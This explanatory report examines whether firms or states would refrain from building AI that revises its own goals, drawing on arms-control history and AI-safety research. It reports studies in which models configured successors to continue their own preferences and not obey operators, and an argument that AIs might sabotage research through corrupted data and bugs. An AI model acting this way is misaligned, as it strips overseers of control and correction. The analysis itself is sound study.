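# Can market and state restraint prevent the development of dangerous technologies? Evidence from arms control and safety regimes

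## What is a system that revises its own top-level goals, and what would it mean to refrain from building one?

Restraint means not developing or not deploying a technology that a firm or state could pursue and has reason to want. Governments and companies have shown restraint with some weapons and products but not others. In artificial intelligence (AI), the idea supports some people's hopeful argument that a system able to revise its own top-level goals, the purposes by which it judges its other goals, will never exist because no firm could sell one and no government would want one. Testing that argument against the history of other technologies first requires a clear definition of such a system.

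### Top-level goals and goal revision

A top-level goal, which philosophers also call a final or terminal goal, is one pursued for its own sake. For example, a man sets his alarm for six to catch the early bus. He wants to catch the bus to keep his job, and he wants the job for the wage, which he needs so that his daughter can grow up safe and well. He has no further reason for wanting that, so his daughter's welfare is a top-level goal. The bus, the job and the wage are instrumental goals, which he holds only as means, so he would forget about the bus if a neighbour offered him a lift.

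AI theorists usually represent a system's top-level goal as a utility function, a formula that scores every possible outcome. Engineers cannot identify such a formula inside today's language models, so a model's "top-level goals" refers loosely to whatever it consistently pursues across many situations.

Goal revision occurs when a system changes its own top-level goals, or those of its successor, and its developers did not specify the change. A company that retrains its chatbot to be more cautious may change the chatbot's goals, but this is not goal revision because the company specified the change. A coding agent that abandons one plan for fixing a bug and tries another is not revising its top-level goals either.

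### Would a rational agent change its final goal?

The usual view is that a capable system would not revise its own top-level goals. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a 2008 conference talk, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argues that such a system has good reason to modify its own software, since it would benefit from a better algorithm for the rest of its existence. But if a modification subtly altered its goal, it would behave badly from then on by the standards of its present goal. Omohundro imagines an agent that loves books and, at an arsonist's suggestion, adopts the goal of burning them. An agent that can foresee this will protect its utility function. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) applies the same logic to a chess robot, which would resist an engineer who tried to make it play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

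The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, calls this "goal-content integrity" and applies it only to final goals. He lists exceptions. An agent might change a final goal to make its promises credible to others, to satisfy or frustrate other agents' preferences about its goals, to become the sort of agent it already wants to be, or to free the storage used by a part of the goal that it will hardly ever need. People do something similar when they decide to have a child whom they expect to value for its own sake, even though they may not much like children now.

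Wolfhart Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, calls the standard view the finality argument and attacks one of its underlying premises, that what an agent wants is wholly separate from what it believes about the world. He argues partly that an agent understands its goal in terms of its picture of the world, so a new picture can change how it understands the goal. In Bostrom's scenario, an AI with the goal of producing paper clips ends up converting the universe into them. If the AI concluded that a piece of bent wire is no longer a paper clip when there is no paper left and nobody to clip it, it would stop long before that point. Totschnig argues that more precise wording would not solve the problem, because technical terms depend on scientific theories, which can be overturned. If a goal mentioned phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things gave off, a modern agent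 would have to guess what the people who wrote it would have wanted had they known better.

Totschnig also argues that a general AI, one with a broad understanding of the world and of its own origins, would understand what goals are and know that a goal is valid only if some value justifies it. It would therefore examine the goal its makers gave it and keep that goal only if it found such a value. A self-driving car cannot do this because it learns only about road traffic. He claims only that such an AI is possible in principle, not that anyone can build one today.

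Totschnig regards the point about validity as incontrovertible, but it seems weaker than the point about meaning. It assumes that an agent will stop pursuing a goal it cannot justify, which Bostrom denies. His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. An agent with a strong enough desire to count grains of sand could understand every argument against doing so and keep counting. The point about meaning depends on weaker assumptions. Even Bostrom, in a passage Totschnig quotes, allows that an AI might undergo something like a scientific revolution and discover that its old ways of thinking about values were confused. For the people affected, it would make little difference whether the AI had changed its goal or only its interpretation of that goal.

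Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) object on other grounds in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*. They argue that an agent that drops its goal breaks no rule of means-end reasoning, because from that moment the goal is no longer its own and it is not required to pursue it. Dropping the goal would then not be irrational, but the agent would still have no reason to do it, since keeping a goal is normally the better way to achieve it. A simpler difficulty is that an agent might try to preserve its goal and fail. If its model of itself is imperfect, it could change its goal through a modification that it took to be harmless.

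### Three routes to goal revision

A developer could intentionally build a system that chooses its own goals, without specifying what those goals should be. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) puts AI that develops its own objectives at the highest level of autonomy and argues against building it.

Goal revision could also emerge as an unintended side effect of learning. The closest experiments concern goals given in a model's instructions, which are probably easier to change than goals acquired in training. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike and colleagues (2025) measured how far language models strayed from an assigned goal during long tasks. All of them drifted more when the task required adaptation over a long period and when they came under adversarial pressure. The researchers most want to prevent "intrinsification", in which an agent comes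 to treat a means, such as making money, as a permanent end. Newer models drift less. In the stock-trading simulation of *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), recent agents mostly kept to the goal of maximising a fictional hedge fund's profits, even under pressure. But when researchers showed them the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often continued its drift instead of correcting course.

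An AI that trains its successor could set the successor's goals. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of an AI fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at 60 percent or more, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) tested how models would configure a more capable successor. They first fine-tuned five open models on short dialogues about identity that expressed no wishes or value judgements. Each version learned to apply the word "I" to one thing: its weights (the numbers that make up the trained network), its running process, its model family, its goal or its preferences. The unmodified models had the successor follow the human operator in 96 percent of answers. Versions that identified with their family, goal or preferences made the successor a continuation of themselves in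 43 to 48 percent.

In another of Hao and Ho's scenarios, where the model would leave no backup behind, even the unmodified models chose to pass on their own preferences about 98 percent of the time. That figure is less alarming because the answer choices did not include leaving the decision to the operator. All of these results are multiple-choice answers about imaginary situations, and no model acted on a real training run. Still, very little training, of an innocent-looking kind, was enough to shift the answers about whom a successor should serve.

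Only a system designed to revise its goals is a product that a company can simply decline to build while keeping the rest of its business. Goal revision through learning is not a separate product. To be sure of avoiding it, a company would need either a reliable test for it or the willingness to give up agents that learn broadly and work for long stretches, which are what its customers pay for. To rule out goal revision in successors, people would have to keep control over what the next model is trained towards, and check that control, while rivals might move faster by giving it up.

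### How recursive self-improvement differs

Most current debate is not about systems that revise their own top-level goals but about recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds its own more capable successors with little or no human involvement. *RSI Is the New AGI* recounts I. J. Good's 1965 argument that a sufficiently advanced machine could improve its own design and rapidly surpass human intelligence. Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that the technology is "not there yet" and not inevitable, but could arrive sooner than most institutions are ready for.

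Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, give a formal definition. A system has a policy *h*, its current way of doing its tasks. It has an inductive bias *B*, which covers the choices that govern how it learns, such as which data it selects and what objective it trains towards. And it has an update function *U*, the procedure that revises *B*. If *A* is the learning process, *E* new experience and *F* feedback on earlier attempts, then one cycle, from *t* to *t*+1, looks like this:

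hₜ₊₁ = A(Bₜ, hₜ, Eₜ₊₁)

(Bₜ₊₁, Uₜ₊₁) = Uₜ(Bₜ, hₜ₊₁, Fₜ₊₁)

The first line describes ordinary learning. The second contains the recursion, in which *U* produces a new version of itself that governs the next cycle. An agent can pass better task skills to its next version without passing on a better way of improving, a distinction that *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) also draws. The formal definition is stricter than the everyday one on this point, but looser about human involvement, since human approval may remain part of the process.

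None of this requires a change of goal. Pu and colleagues illustrate the definition with a coding agent that keeps submitting untested patches. The agent can add an instruction to run tests first, which changes *h*. It can change its rule for picking training examples, which changes *B*. Or it can replace the procedure that adjusts such rules with a search over several candidates, which changes *U*. The task objective and the criteria for accepting a change stay fixed in all three cases. Bostrom's paper-clip AI is the extreme case, since it improves itself into a superintelligence while keeping its final goal. Goals can also change without this kind of self-improvement, since the AI in Totschnig's argument only has to learn about the world.

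Recursive self-improvement and goal revision overlap in *B*, which can include the training objective. A system that is free to rewrite *B* may therefore be able to rewrite its successors' goals. Pu and colleagues draw the line at "a unilateral redefinition of success by the improver". They report a small-scale version of the problem from an experiment in which an AI's skills and the evaluator that graded them evolved together. Once the researchers removed the evaluator's fixed reference points, almost every case passed on one measure of report-writing. Anthropic worries that misalignment that is rare in today's models could compound as models build their successors. So a company racing towards recursive self-improvement may open a route to goal revision without wanting it.

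### Kinds of restraint

A technology can go unbuilt for reasons other than restraint. In a footnote, Bostrom considers why an agent powerful enough to have no rivals might leave a technology undeveloped. It might have no use for the technology or find it too expensive, neither of which is restraint. It would be closer to restraint if the agent held a value that forbids the technology, feared for its own stability, or had bound itself by a commitment. Firms and states do have rivals, and Bostrom adds that arms races give reasons to build that an agent without rivals would lack.

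Restraint is unilateral when an actor adopts it without a matching promise from rivals, coordinated when rivals adopt it together by treaty or agreement, and imposed when law, sanctions, export controls or force leave the actor no choice. In discussing a pause in AI development, Anthropic wrote that one laboratory could stop tomorrow, but that this would mainly change who is in front. A coordinated stop would do more, but it would require several laboratories in several countries to halt under the same conditions.

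Restraint can also apply at different stages. An actor may decline to research a technology, to develop it, to deploy it, or to use it once deployed, as with a missile that stays in its silo. For most weapons, stopping late still prevents most of the harm. A system that revised its goals could do damage while still in the laboratory, so a promise not to deploy it would protect people less than a promise not to deploy a bomb.

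Four more terms recur in the history of arms control and safety regulation:

- Dual use means having both civilian and harmful or military uses. A fermentation tank that grows bacteria for a vaccine can grow them for a weapon.
- Verification is the means by which one party checks that another is keeping a promise. Anthropic separates it from the lower standard of detecting that something is going on at all, and thinks AI is hard even by that standard, because training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos.
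- A chokepoint is a scarce input without which nobody can make the technology, such as enriched uranium or advanced chips. Whoever controls it can restrain others.
- An externality is a harm that falls on people other than those who decide and profit, as when a factory's smoke drifts over the next town.

### The claim, and what would count as evidence

The strongest version of the claim that nobody will build goal-revising AI relies on self-interest rather than good character. A firm or an army would get less value from a system that might stop pursuing its purposes than from one that would keep pursuing them. The danger would fall first on the builder, who could not simply leave others to bear it. Since a rival who built such a system would gain nothing, everyone would refrain unilaterally, without treaties, inspectors or chokepoints.

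History supports this claim to the extent that actors who could build a dangerous technology, had some reason to want it, and faced rivals who might build it first still held back for decades without being forced to. The strongest evidence would be cases where they held back because the technology threatened its own makers. The evidence against the claim would be states or firms that went ahead with technologies that endangered themselves, stopped only when a law or a stronger power made them, or promised to stop and continued in secret. Secrecy also makes the record look better than it was, because an undiscovered programme looks like restraint.

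Weapons are a natural comparison for systems designed to revise their own goals, since states set out to build weapons and can decide not to. When goal revision arises through learning or in a successor system, a closer comparison is an aircraft with a hidden flaw or a consumer product that turns out to poison people, because the maker wanted the product but not the danger. Even if states have a good record of deciding not to build weapons, that would be weak evidence that makers find such unintended dangers in time, or give up the product when they do.

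## Why might nobody build such a system, and why might somebody do it anyway?

Self-interest may deter companies from building such a system, because customers may not want it. A firm that buys an AI agent to keep its accounts gains nothing from the risk that the agent will one day decide the accounts aren't worth keeping, so it will prefer a rival product without that risk. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, points out that employers often feel this way about people too, preferring staff who predictably follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in ways nobody foresaw.

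Liability is another reason not to build such a system. A company whose product injures people can expect lawsuits, fines and lost sales. Its defense in court would be weak if it had deliberately built a system to choose its own purposes, because it could hardly argue that nobody foresaw the harm.

Governments want weapons that obey. Armies already work hard to prevent mutiny, and they would have little use for a drone that could change sides. The government that deployed such a weapon would probably also be the first within its range.

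### Drexler's argument that such agents have nothing to sell

The engineer Drexler (2019) gives the fullest version of the argument in *Reframing Superintelligence*. He writes about agents that transform themselves without any fixed limit, which would include agents that rewrite their own goals. He pictures advanced AI as a growing collection of services, each with a bounded task such as translation or aircraft design. One of these services develops new ones, building and testing a stable system whenever a customer needs something new. The collection can therefore do anything useful that a self-transforming agent could do, and Drexler concludes that such agents "lose their instrumental value even as their implementation becomes more accessible".

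A system with a bounded task can still be intelligent. A translation service might draw on a deep knowledge of chemistry, psychology and history, but use it only to translate texts. The system also does not have to keep learning once customers have it. A maker of self-driving cars can pool the experience of its whole fleet, train a better version centrally, test it and then send it to every car. A product that stays fixed after testing has fewer chances to change its goals than one that keeps learning while in use.

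Drexler expects recursive self-improvement, in the sense that AI will automate more and more of the research that improves AI. He thinks this research will be spread across many separate tools, so no single agent will have to rewrite itself. His argument therefore gives firms a reason to avoid building agents that revise their own goals, but not to avoid recursive self-improvement.

The argument also doesn't show that nobody will build the agents. Drexler himself thinks that general-purpose AI agents are likely to appear "unless actively prevented", and that somebody could use the same AI services to make a dangerous one. He is especially worried about people building highly adaptive agents with open-ended goals, such as making as much money as possible. His picture of the market is also somewhat out of date, since customers now pay for agents that work for long stretches on loosely described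 tasks.

### Would an AI decline to improve itself?

Even if people were willing to go ahead, the AI might not be. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the law professor Salib (2024) argues that most AIs capable of recursive self-improvement would have good reasons not to attempt it, because the improved version might have different goals and would be better at achieving them.

Suppose an AI learns to make paper clips by bending wire and comes to value bending for its own sake. It trains a more capable successor with the same reward signal. The successor discovers that casting clips in moulds earns more reward, and it comes to value casting. Anyone who just wanted paper clips would welcome this, but the first AI now has a stronger rival for its metal.

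Salib points to experiments in which AIs learned the wrong goal in a similar way. In one, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests in a virtual world where keys were scarce. When they moved it to a world with twice as many keys as chests, it collected every key before opening the last chest. It seemed to value the keys themselves. An AI could try to avoid this problem by giving its successor an exact copy of its own goal, but if the goal is "maximise the clips that I make", the "I" in the copy would refer to the successor.

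Salib argues that whether an AI would hold back depends on the order in which it becomes able to see the danger, improve itself, and align a successor with its own goals. He expects the abilities to arrive in that order, because most people can grasp the danger, only a few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment. An AI of roughly human ability would then see the danger and stop, so progress would level off until somebody solved alignment, "at least if the AIs have any say".

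That is a large condition. Salib accepts that people might push AI to superhuman levels themselves. His argument also excludes narrow systems with no awareness of their own goals, which people could use for AI research without risk of refusal. And an AI that mainly wants to follow instructions would have little reason to refuse to work on its successor. In Hao and Ho's tests, unmodified models usually made the successor follow the human operator, which is not what one would expect from an AI intent on protecting its own goals. Salib suggests that AIs that did want to stop the process might corrupt researchers' data and add bugs to their code, a form of restraint that few people would find reassuring.

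Philosophers use the term "motivational defeater" for anything that stops an "intelligence explosion" (the runaway self-improvement that Good described in 1965) because somebody does not want it to happen. People or AIs may be disinclined to take the next step, which corresponds to unilateral restraint, or others may actively prevent them from taking it, which corresponds to imposed restraint. War or a shortage of resources would instead be a situational defeater.

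One objection is that a single highly capable AI that badly wants to create more capable successors could set off the explosion, even if everyone else were reluctant. This objection is strongest if that AI is the first of its kind, because existing AIs of similar ability but more caution might be able to contain it. Active prevention has a different weakness, which is that somebody has to keep it up indefinitely.

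### When most of the harm falls on other people

The market argument works only if whoever decides to build the system also suffers the consequences. Grace doubts that this is fully true. She expects customers to choose AI that is much less single-minded in pursuing goals than it could be, but still more agentic than would be best for society, because some of the side effects harm people other than the user.

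An example with invented numbers shows how large the gap can be. Suppose building first raises a firm's chance of winning a $100 billion market by 50 percentage points. Suppose also that building carries a 1 percent chance of causing $50 trillion in harm, of which the firm would bear 1 percent.

- The firm's expected gain is 50 percent of $100 billion, or $50 billion.
- The firm's expected cost is 1 percent of 1 percent of $50 trillion, or $5 billion.
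- Society's expected cost is 1 percent of $50 trillion, or $500 billion.

The firm makes a net gain of $45 billion, so it builds the system. Society's net loss is more than $450 billion ($500 billion minus the firm's $50 billion), because much of the firm's gain is market share that a rival would otherwise have had.

The firm would hold back only if it had to bear more than 10 percent of the harm, and courts could not easily make it pay that much. A company worth $500 billion would be bankrupt after paying 1 percent of a $50 trillion harm, and its shareholders would lose nothing more if the award were larger. Liability therefore deters catastrophes poorly, even though it works well for ordinary accidents.

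The calculation weakens the self-interest argument less when the product is a system designed to revise its own goals. If customers do not want such a system, building it first wins no market, so the firm would not gain the $50 billion and even an expected cost of $5 billion would deter it. The calculation applies much better to a product that customers want but that has a small chance of going badly wrong, which could describe a system for recursive self-improvement.

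### A race that the winner can also lose

Competition can produce the same result even when a disaster would hurt the builder as much as anyone else. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows this with a simple model of a race to build the first powerful AI.

Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *µ* with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. A team's score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

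A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. The team does not mind who wins if *e* is 0, but thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose that no team knows how capable it is, or how capable the others are. They all choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team now lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning goes up by about *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to the team, because its AI works with probability *s* and it then avoids the loss *e*. Against this, in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway, a disaster has become more likely by *ε*. Teams stop cutting corners when the gain and the cost are equal:

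se/µ = 1/n, which gives s = µ/(en)

If *µ*/(*en*) comes to 1 or more, every team takes full precautions. Otherwise the risk of disaster is 1 − *µ*/(*en*). Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens when each team knows its own capability, and when every team knows everyone's. With *µ* set to 1, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | All know everyone's capability |
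|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Adding teams raises the risk here because each team is less likely to win and so has less to lose by neglecting safety. Lower enmity reduces the risk because losing to a rival matters less. Surprisingly, knowing more about the teams' strength can raise the risk. A team that knows it is weak will take more safety risks to catch up, and a leader that sees a rival close behind will cut its own precautions to stay ahead. At lower enmity, though, teams that already know their own strength are safer if they also know everyone else's.

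The risk also depends on *µ*, the importance of capability. If *µ* is 2 instead of 1, two bitter enemies who know nothing about their capabilities take full precautions, and the risk falls to zero. If *µ* is high enough and each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can even reduce the risk, because the winner is then unlikely to be one of the weak teams that skimp on precautions.

The model's numbers are not forecasts, and its teams cannot decide against building, which is the option that matters most here. Even a team that chooses complete safety enters the race, so the model can show how carelessly teams might build but not whether they would refrain.

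In a footnote, Salib suggests that AI development may be what game theorists call a stag hunt, which has two stable outcomes: either everybody builds because everybody else is building, or nobody builds because everybody fears the result. Rivals might reach the second outcome by bargaining, but that would be coordinated restraint. The claim that firms and states will refrain without any agreement holds only if they would not want the system even when they expected a rival to build it. That is plausible for a weapon that might turn against its builder, but much less plausible for AI that speeds up AI research.

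### One builder is enough

If ten organisations could build a goal-revising system, and each independently had a 5 percent chance of doing so, the chance that all ten would refrain would be 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60 percent. That leaves about a 40 percent chance that at least one would build it, even though each is very likely to refrain. The chance would be about 14 percent with three such organisations, and about 10 percent with ten that each had a 1 percent chance of building it.

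Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that somebody may go ahead with a harmful project even if everyone has the common good at heart. Each actor estimates whether the project would do more good than harm, and each estimate contains some random error. The project goes ahead if the most optimistic actor thinks it is worthwhile, and the more actors there are, the more the highest estimate is likely to exceed the true value. In one of their examples, a single actor has about a 16 percent chance of mistaking a harmful project for a good one, and with four actors the chance that at least one makes this mistake rises to about 50 percent. Their historical cases include Thomas Austin, a landowner who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many others could have done the same, and the descendants of his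 rabbits ruined large areas of farmland.

The 40 percent figure assumes that the ten organisations decide independently. AI researchers read the same papers and move between the same companies, so they are likely to make some of the same mistakes. If all ten organisations always reached the same decision, the chance of anyone building the system would be 5 percent.

Actors who understand the unilateralist's curse can also correct for it by asking what it would mean if they were the only ones in favour. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that not all agents are subject to the curse. Bostrom and colleagues would agree that sufficiently rational agents can manage it, but they doubt that people can do the necessary calculations in practice. They also consider the objection that mavericks have often done a great deal of good, as when Daniel Ellsberg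 leaked the Pentagon Papers, the secret US government history of the Vietnam War. They reply partly that people may remember the successes better than the failures.

Self-interest makes any one actor unlikely to build a goal-revising AI, but it doesn't rule it out. It also restrains only actors who want an AI they can sell or command. A researcher who was curious, or who believed that an advanced AI ought to choose its own purposes, would not be deterred by a lack of customers.

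Over a long enough period, even a tiny minority might be enough to build such a system. *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) proposes a "technological completion conjecture", which holds that people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, as long as scientific and technological development does not effectively stop. Bostrom reasons that general progress makes neglected technologies easier to develop, until a very small effort is enough. For example, Charles Babbage designed a programmable mechanical calculator in the nineteenth century, and by 1991 engineers had built most of it.

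Bostrom says the conjecture could be false in two ways. Some capability might be so difficult that no amount of effort would achieve it, or people might never develop a technology that they could have developed. Advocates of restraint hope for the second. In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg considers a more literal objection, that a civilisation with finite resources cannot build every possible machine. He finds this uninteresting because what matters is whether people could obtain a capability if they wanted it. He adds that it may be enough for one person or a small group to want it.

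The conjecture is weaker evidence against restraint than it appears. It sets no date, and Bostrom says explicitly that people may obtain a capability and never use it. It is also about capabilities, and there may be several ways to obtain the same one. If Drexler is right that stable services can do everything useful that a self-transforming agent could do, people could obtain those capabilities without building the agent.

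Sandberg's survey of past bans also gives some support to the self-interest argument. He finds that bans can work when few people want a technology, when it needs large and visible facilities, or when one authority makes and enforces the decision. Bans on human reproductive cloning seem to have held simply because hardly anyone wanted it. Bans tend to fail when the incentives are strong, many parties are involved, and a small group can do the work cheaply and out of sight. None of the bans he looked at was completely effective.

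### If goal revision is an unintended side effect

Lack of demand for goal revision won't prevent it from emerging as a side effect of an agent that customers do want, and they may have no way of seeing the tendency. Low demand held back human cloning, but it wouldn't have the same effect here because customers would still want the agent.

The arguments from liability and military command still apply, but less strongly, because having a reason to look for the problem doesn't give developers and armies the ability to find it. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, discuss the objection that catastrophe would be bad for business, so even companies interested only in profit will invest in safety. They call this reasonable in principle, but reply that unwanted behaviour may be hard to foresee before deployment, so well-meaning developers and regulators may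 lack the tools to prevent it. An AI might also appear safe during development and become dangerous afterwards.

Drexler's argument is also partly right. If companies sold narrow services that stopped learning after testing, the services' goals would have less opportunity to drift. But he warns that services working together might develop risky, agent-like behaviour that nobody intended, and he sees no clear boundary between safe services and unsafe agents. The protection therefore depends on companies keeping to a particular way of building AI.

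Salib's argument fails to the extent that an AI cannot predict changes to its own goals. An AI may not want different goals and still acquire them by accident. In a shorter version of his paper, Salib doubts that an AI could predict such drift just before it happened, unless it had learned to interpret its own inner workings. Afterwards it would be too late, because the changed AI would want to keep its new goals.

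The externality and the race, by contrast, both become more worrying. Customers now want the product, so the firm in the calculation really does stand to gain $50 billion. In the race model, 1 − *s* can represent the chance that the winning AI abandons its makers' goals, and every team has a reason to let that chance rise.

The calculation for ten actors also holds if 5 percent is each actor's chance of an accident. However, the remedies for the unilateralist's curse are harder to apply in that case. An organisation learns little by asking whether it is alone in favouring goal revision if no organisation favours it. It would have to ask whether it is alone in favouring the training of highly capable agents at all, and even the most optimistic developer is unlikely to be alone in that.

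## Why do so few countries have nuclear weapons?

Nuclear weapons are a hard test of restraint because they do what their owners want, which gives governments a much stronger reason to build them than to build an AI that might choose its own purposes. In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, a reporter asked President John F. Kennedy whether he still hoped for a nuclear test ban treaty. Kennedy replied that he could imagine a president in the 1970s facing a world in which "15 or 20 or 25 nations may have these weapons" (Kennedy, 1963, *The President's News Conference*).

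Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. The secret study behind Kennedy's warning named eight countries that might have the bomb by 1973, according to a 2023 article in the magazine Asterisk by Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at the grantmaker Longview Philanthropy. China and Israel had built it by that date, India and South Africa built it later, and Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany never did.

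In *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, Bleek (2017) counts 31 countries that at least explored the idea of a nuclear weapons programme. Seventeen launched one, and ten acquired weapons they could deliver. Those ten are today's nine nuclear-armed states plus South Africa, which later dismantled its bombs. So 14 countries explored the idea and went no further, and seven started a programme but never finished it.

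Other scholars count differently. Matthijs Maas, in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), gives a range of 31 to 38 programmes that states undertook or considered, and says they abandoned most of them. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a programme. Jo and Gartzke, whose dataset lists nuclear programmes by country and year, leave out Egypt because it never obtained the large reactors it needed to make plutonium. They also leave out Australia, which took part in Britain's programme in the 1950s but did not run its own.

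As far as anyone knows, about 160 countries have never considered building a nuclear weapon. Most of them lacked the means or a pressing reason to build one, so the useful evidence about restraint comes from the 31 countries that did consider it.

### How the non-proliferation regime works

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, treats its members unequally. The five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) may keep their weapons, but promise not to help others get them and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology. A member can leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests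 at risk. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined.

The inspections concentrate on fissile material, the highly enriched uranium or plutonium that explodes in a bomb, because producing it is the main obstacle to building one. The basic principles of bomb design have been public for decades. Uranium ore is too common to control, although the historian Alex Wellerstein describes how officials of the Manhattan Project, the wartime American bomb programme, tried to secure the rights to every significant known deposit. Obtaining ore is much easier than turning it into fissile material, which usually takes a large, expensive plant.

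A uranium bomb needs uranium-235. Natural uranium contains about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for each atom of uranium-235, and a country has to remove most of the uranium-238 by enrichment, usually in thousands of fast-spinning centrifuges. Power station fuel, at 4.5 percent uranium-235, has about 21 atoms of uranium-238 left for each atom of uranium-235. At 60 percent there are two for every three, and at 90 percent, which is weapons grade, there is one for every nine. A plant that makes reactor fuel has therefore done most of the enrichment needed for a bomb. The other route is plutonium, which forms inside ordinary reactors and which a reprocessing plant can separate from the used fuel. Both routes are dual use, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows both kinds of plant as long as inspectors can monitor them.

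The inspectors come from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna, and much of their work resembles auditing a warehouse. For each site and period they calculate:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + material received − material sent out − closing stock

If nobody has taken any nuclear material, the amount inspectors measure at a site should match the amount in its records, apart from measurement error. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kilograms of plutonium, as roughly enough for one bomb. Comparing records with measurements works well at a small site. But at a plant that separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, a 1 percent measurement error is 80 kilograms, enough for about ten bombs, so inspectors there rely much more on cameras, seals and frequent visits.

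Accounting also fails completely if a country hides a whole site. Iraq belonged to the treaty and let inspectors into the places it had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, they learned that it had been running a large secret weapons programme, some of it at a nuclear complex they had been visiting regularly. In response, the IAEA drew up the Additional Protocol, under which a country hands over much more information and inspectors can visit undeclared places at short notice and take samples. Specks of enriched uranium on a wall can expose a hidden plant. But the protocol is voluntary, and according to Robichaud, it was in force in 140 countries.

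Exporters added controls of their own. In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. That year exporting countries agreed on a "trigger list" of equipment that they would sell only if the IAEA could inspect it, and several of them began meeting in a group that became the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

The Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan evaded these controls. In the 1970s he copied centrifuge designs while working in the Netherlands and used them for Pakistan's bomb. His network then bought parts from firms and middlemen in several countries and sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The network collapsed after American and British intelligence tracked a shipment of parts to Libya in 2003, and Libya gave up its programme that December. Export controls made the bomb slower and more expensive to build,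 but they could not stop a determined and patient government from getting it.

### Why most governments stayed out

Robichaud argues that the vast majority of countries weighed the advantages and disadvantages of the bomb and decided against it. Few scholars would dispute that, but they disagree about why the disadvantages seemed so large or the advantages so small. The reason matters a great deal for this report, because a country that forgoes the bomb after an ally threatens to abandon it has not shown much restraint of its own.

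In *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* (1996), the political scientist Scott Sagan set out three models. In the security model, a state builds the bomb when it faces a threat it can't meet any other way, and abstains when the threat fades or an ally offers protection. In the domestic politics model, scientists, officers and politicians push for the bomb because it serves their budgets or careers, and the outcome depends on who wins the argument. In the norms model, a state's decision depends on what the bomb symbolizes. France in the 1960s could see it as a sign of great-power status, but by the 1990s, when Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory, keeping them would have made Ukraine look like a pariah. *Reassessing Why States Build or Forgo Nuclear Weapons* (2021) applied such models to Pakistan, France, Egypt and South Africa, and concluded that each explained something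 but none was enough alone.

Etel Solingen developed the domestic explanation in *Nuclear Logics* (2007). She argues that leaders whose supporters depend on trade and foreign investment avoid the bomb because pursuing it would put both at risk. Leaders who rely on protected industries and the army have less to lose. This would explain why Japan, South Korea and Taiwan have no nuclear weapons, even though they are in a dangerous region and could build them, while Iraq, Libya and North Korea all tried to get them.

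In *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation* (2006), Jacques Hymans looks instead at individual leaders and argues that most never really want to take a step as drastic as building nuclear weapons. The exceptions are what he calls oppositional nationalists, who intensely fear a particular foreign enemy and are proud enough to think their country can stand up to it alone. Such people seldom come to power, so on this view the small number of nuclear states is much less surprising than Kennedy would have thought.

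If Solingen and Hymans are right, most countries held back without needing to be pressured, but other researchers find a good deal of coercion. In *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* (2015), Gene Gerzhoy argues that West Germany's leaders wanted the option of their own weapons and dropped it because the United States made continued military protection depend on their doing so. His account differs from the common scholarly view that West Germany felt safe enough under American protection to do without the bomb. American threats also led South Korea to cancel the purchase of a French reprocessing plant in the 1970s.

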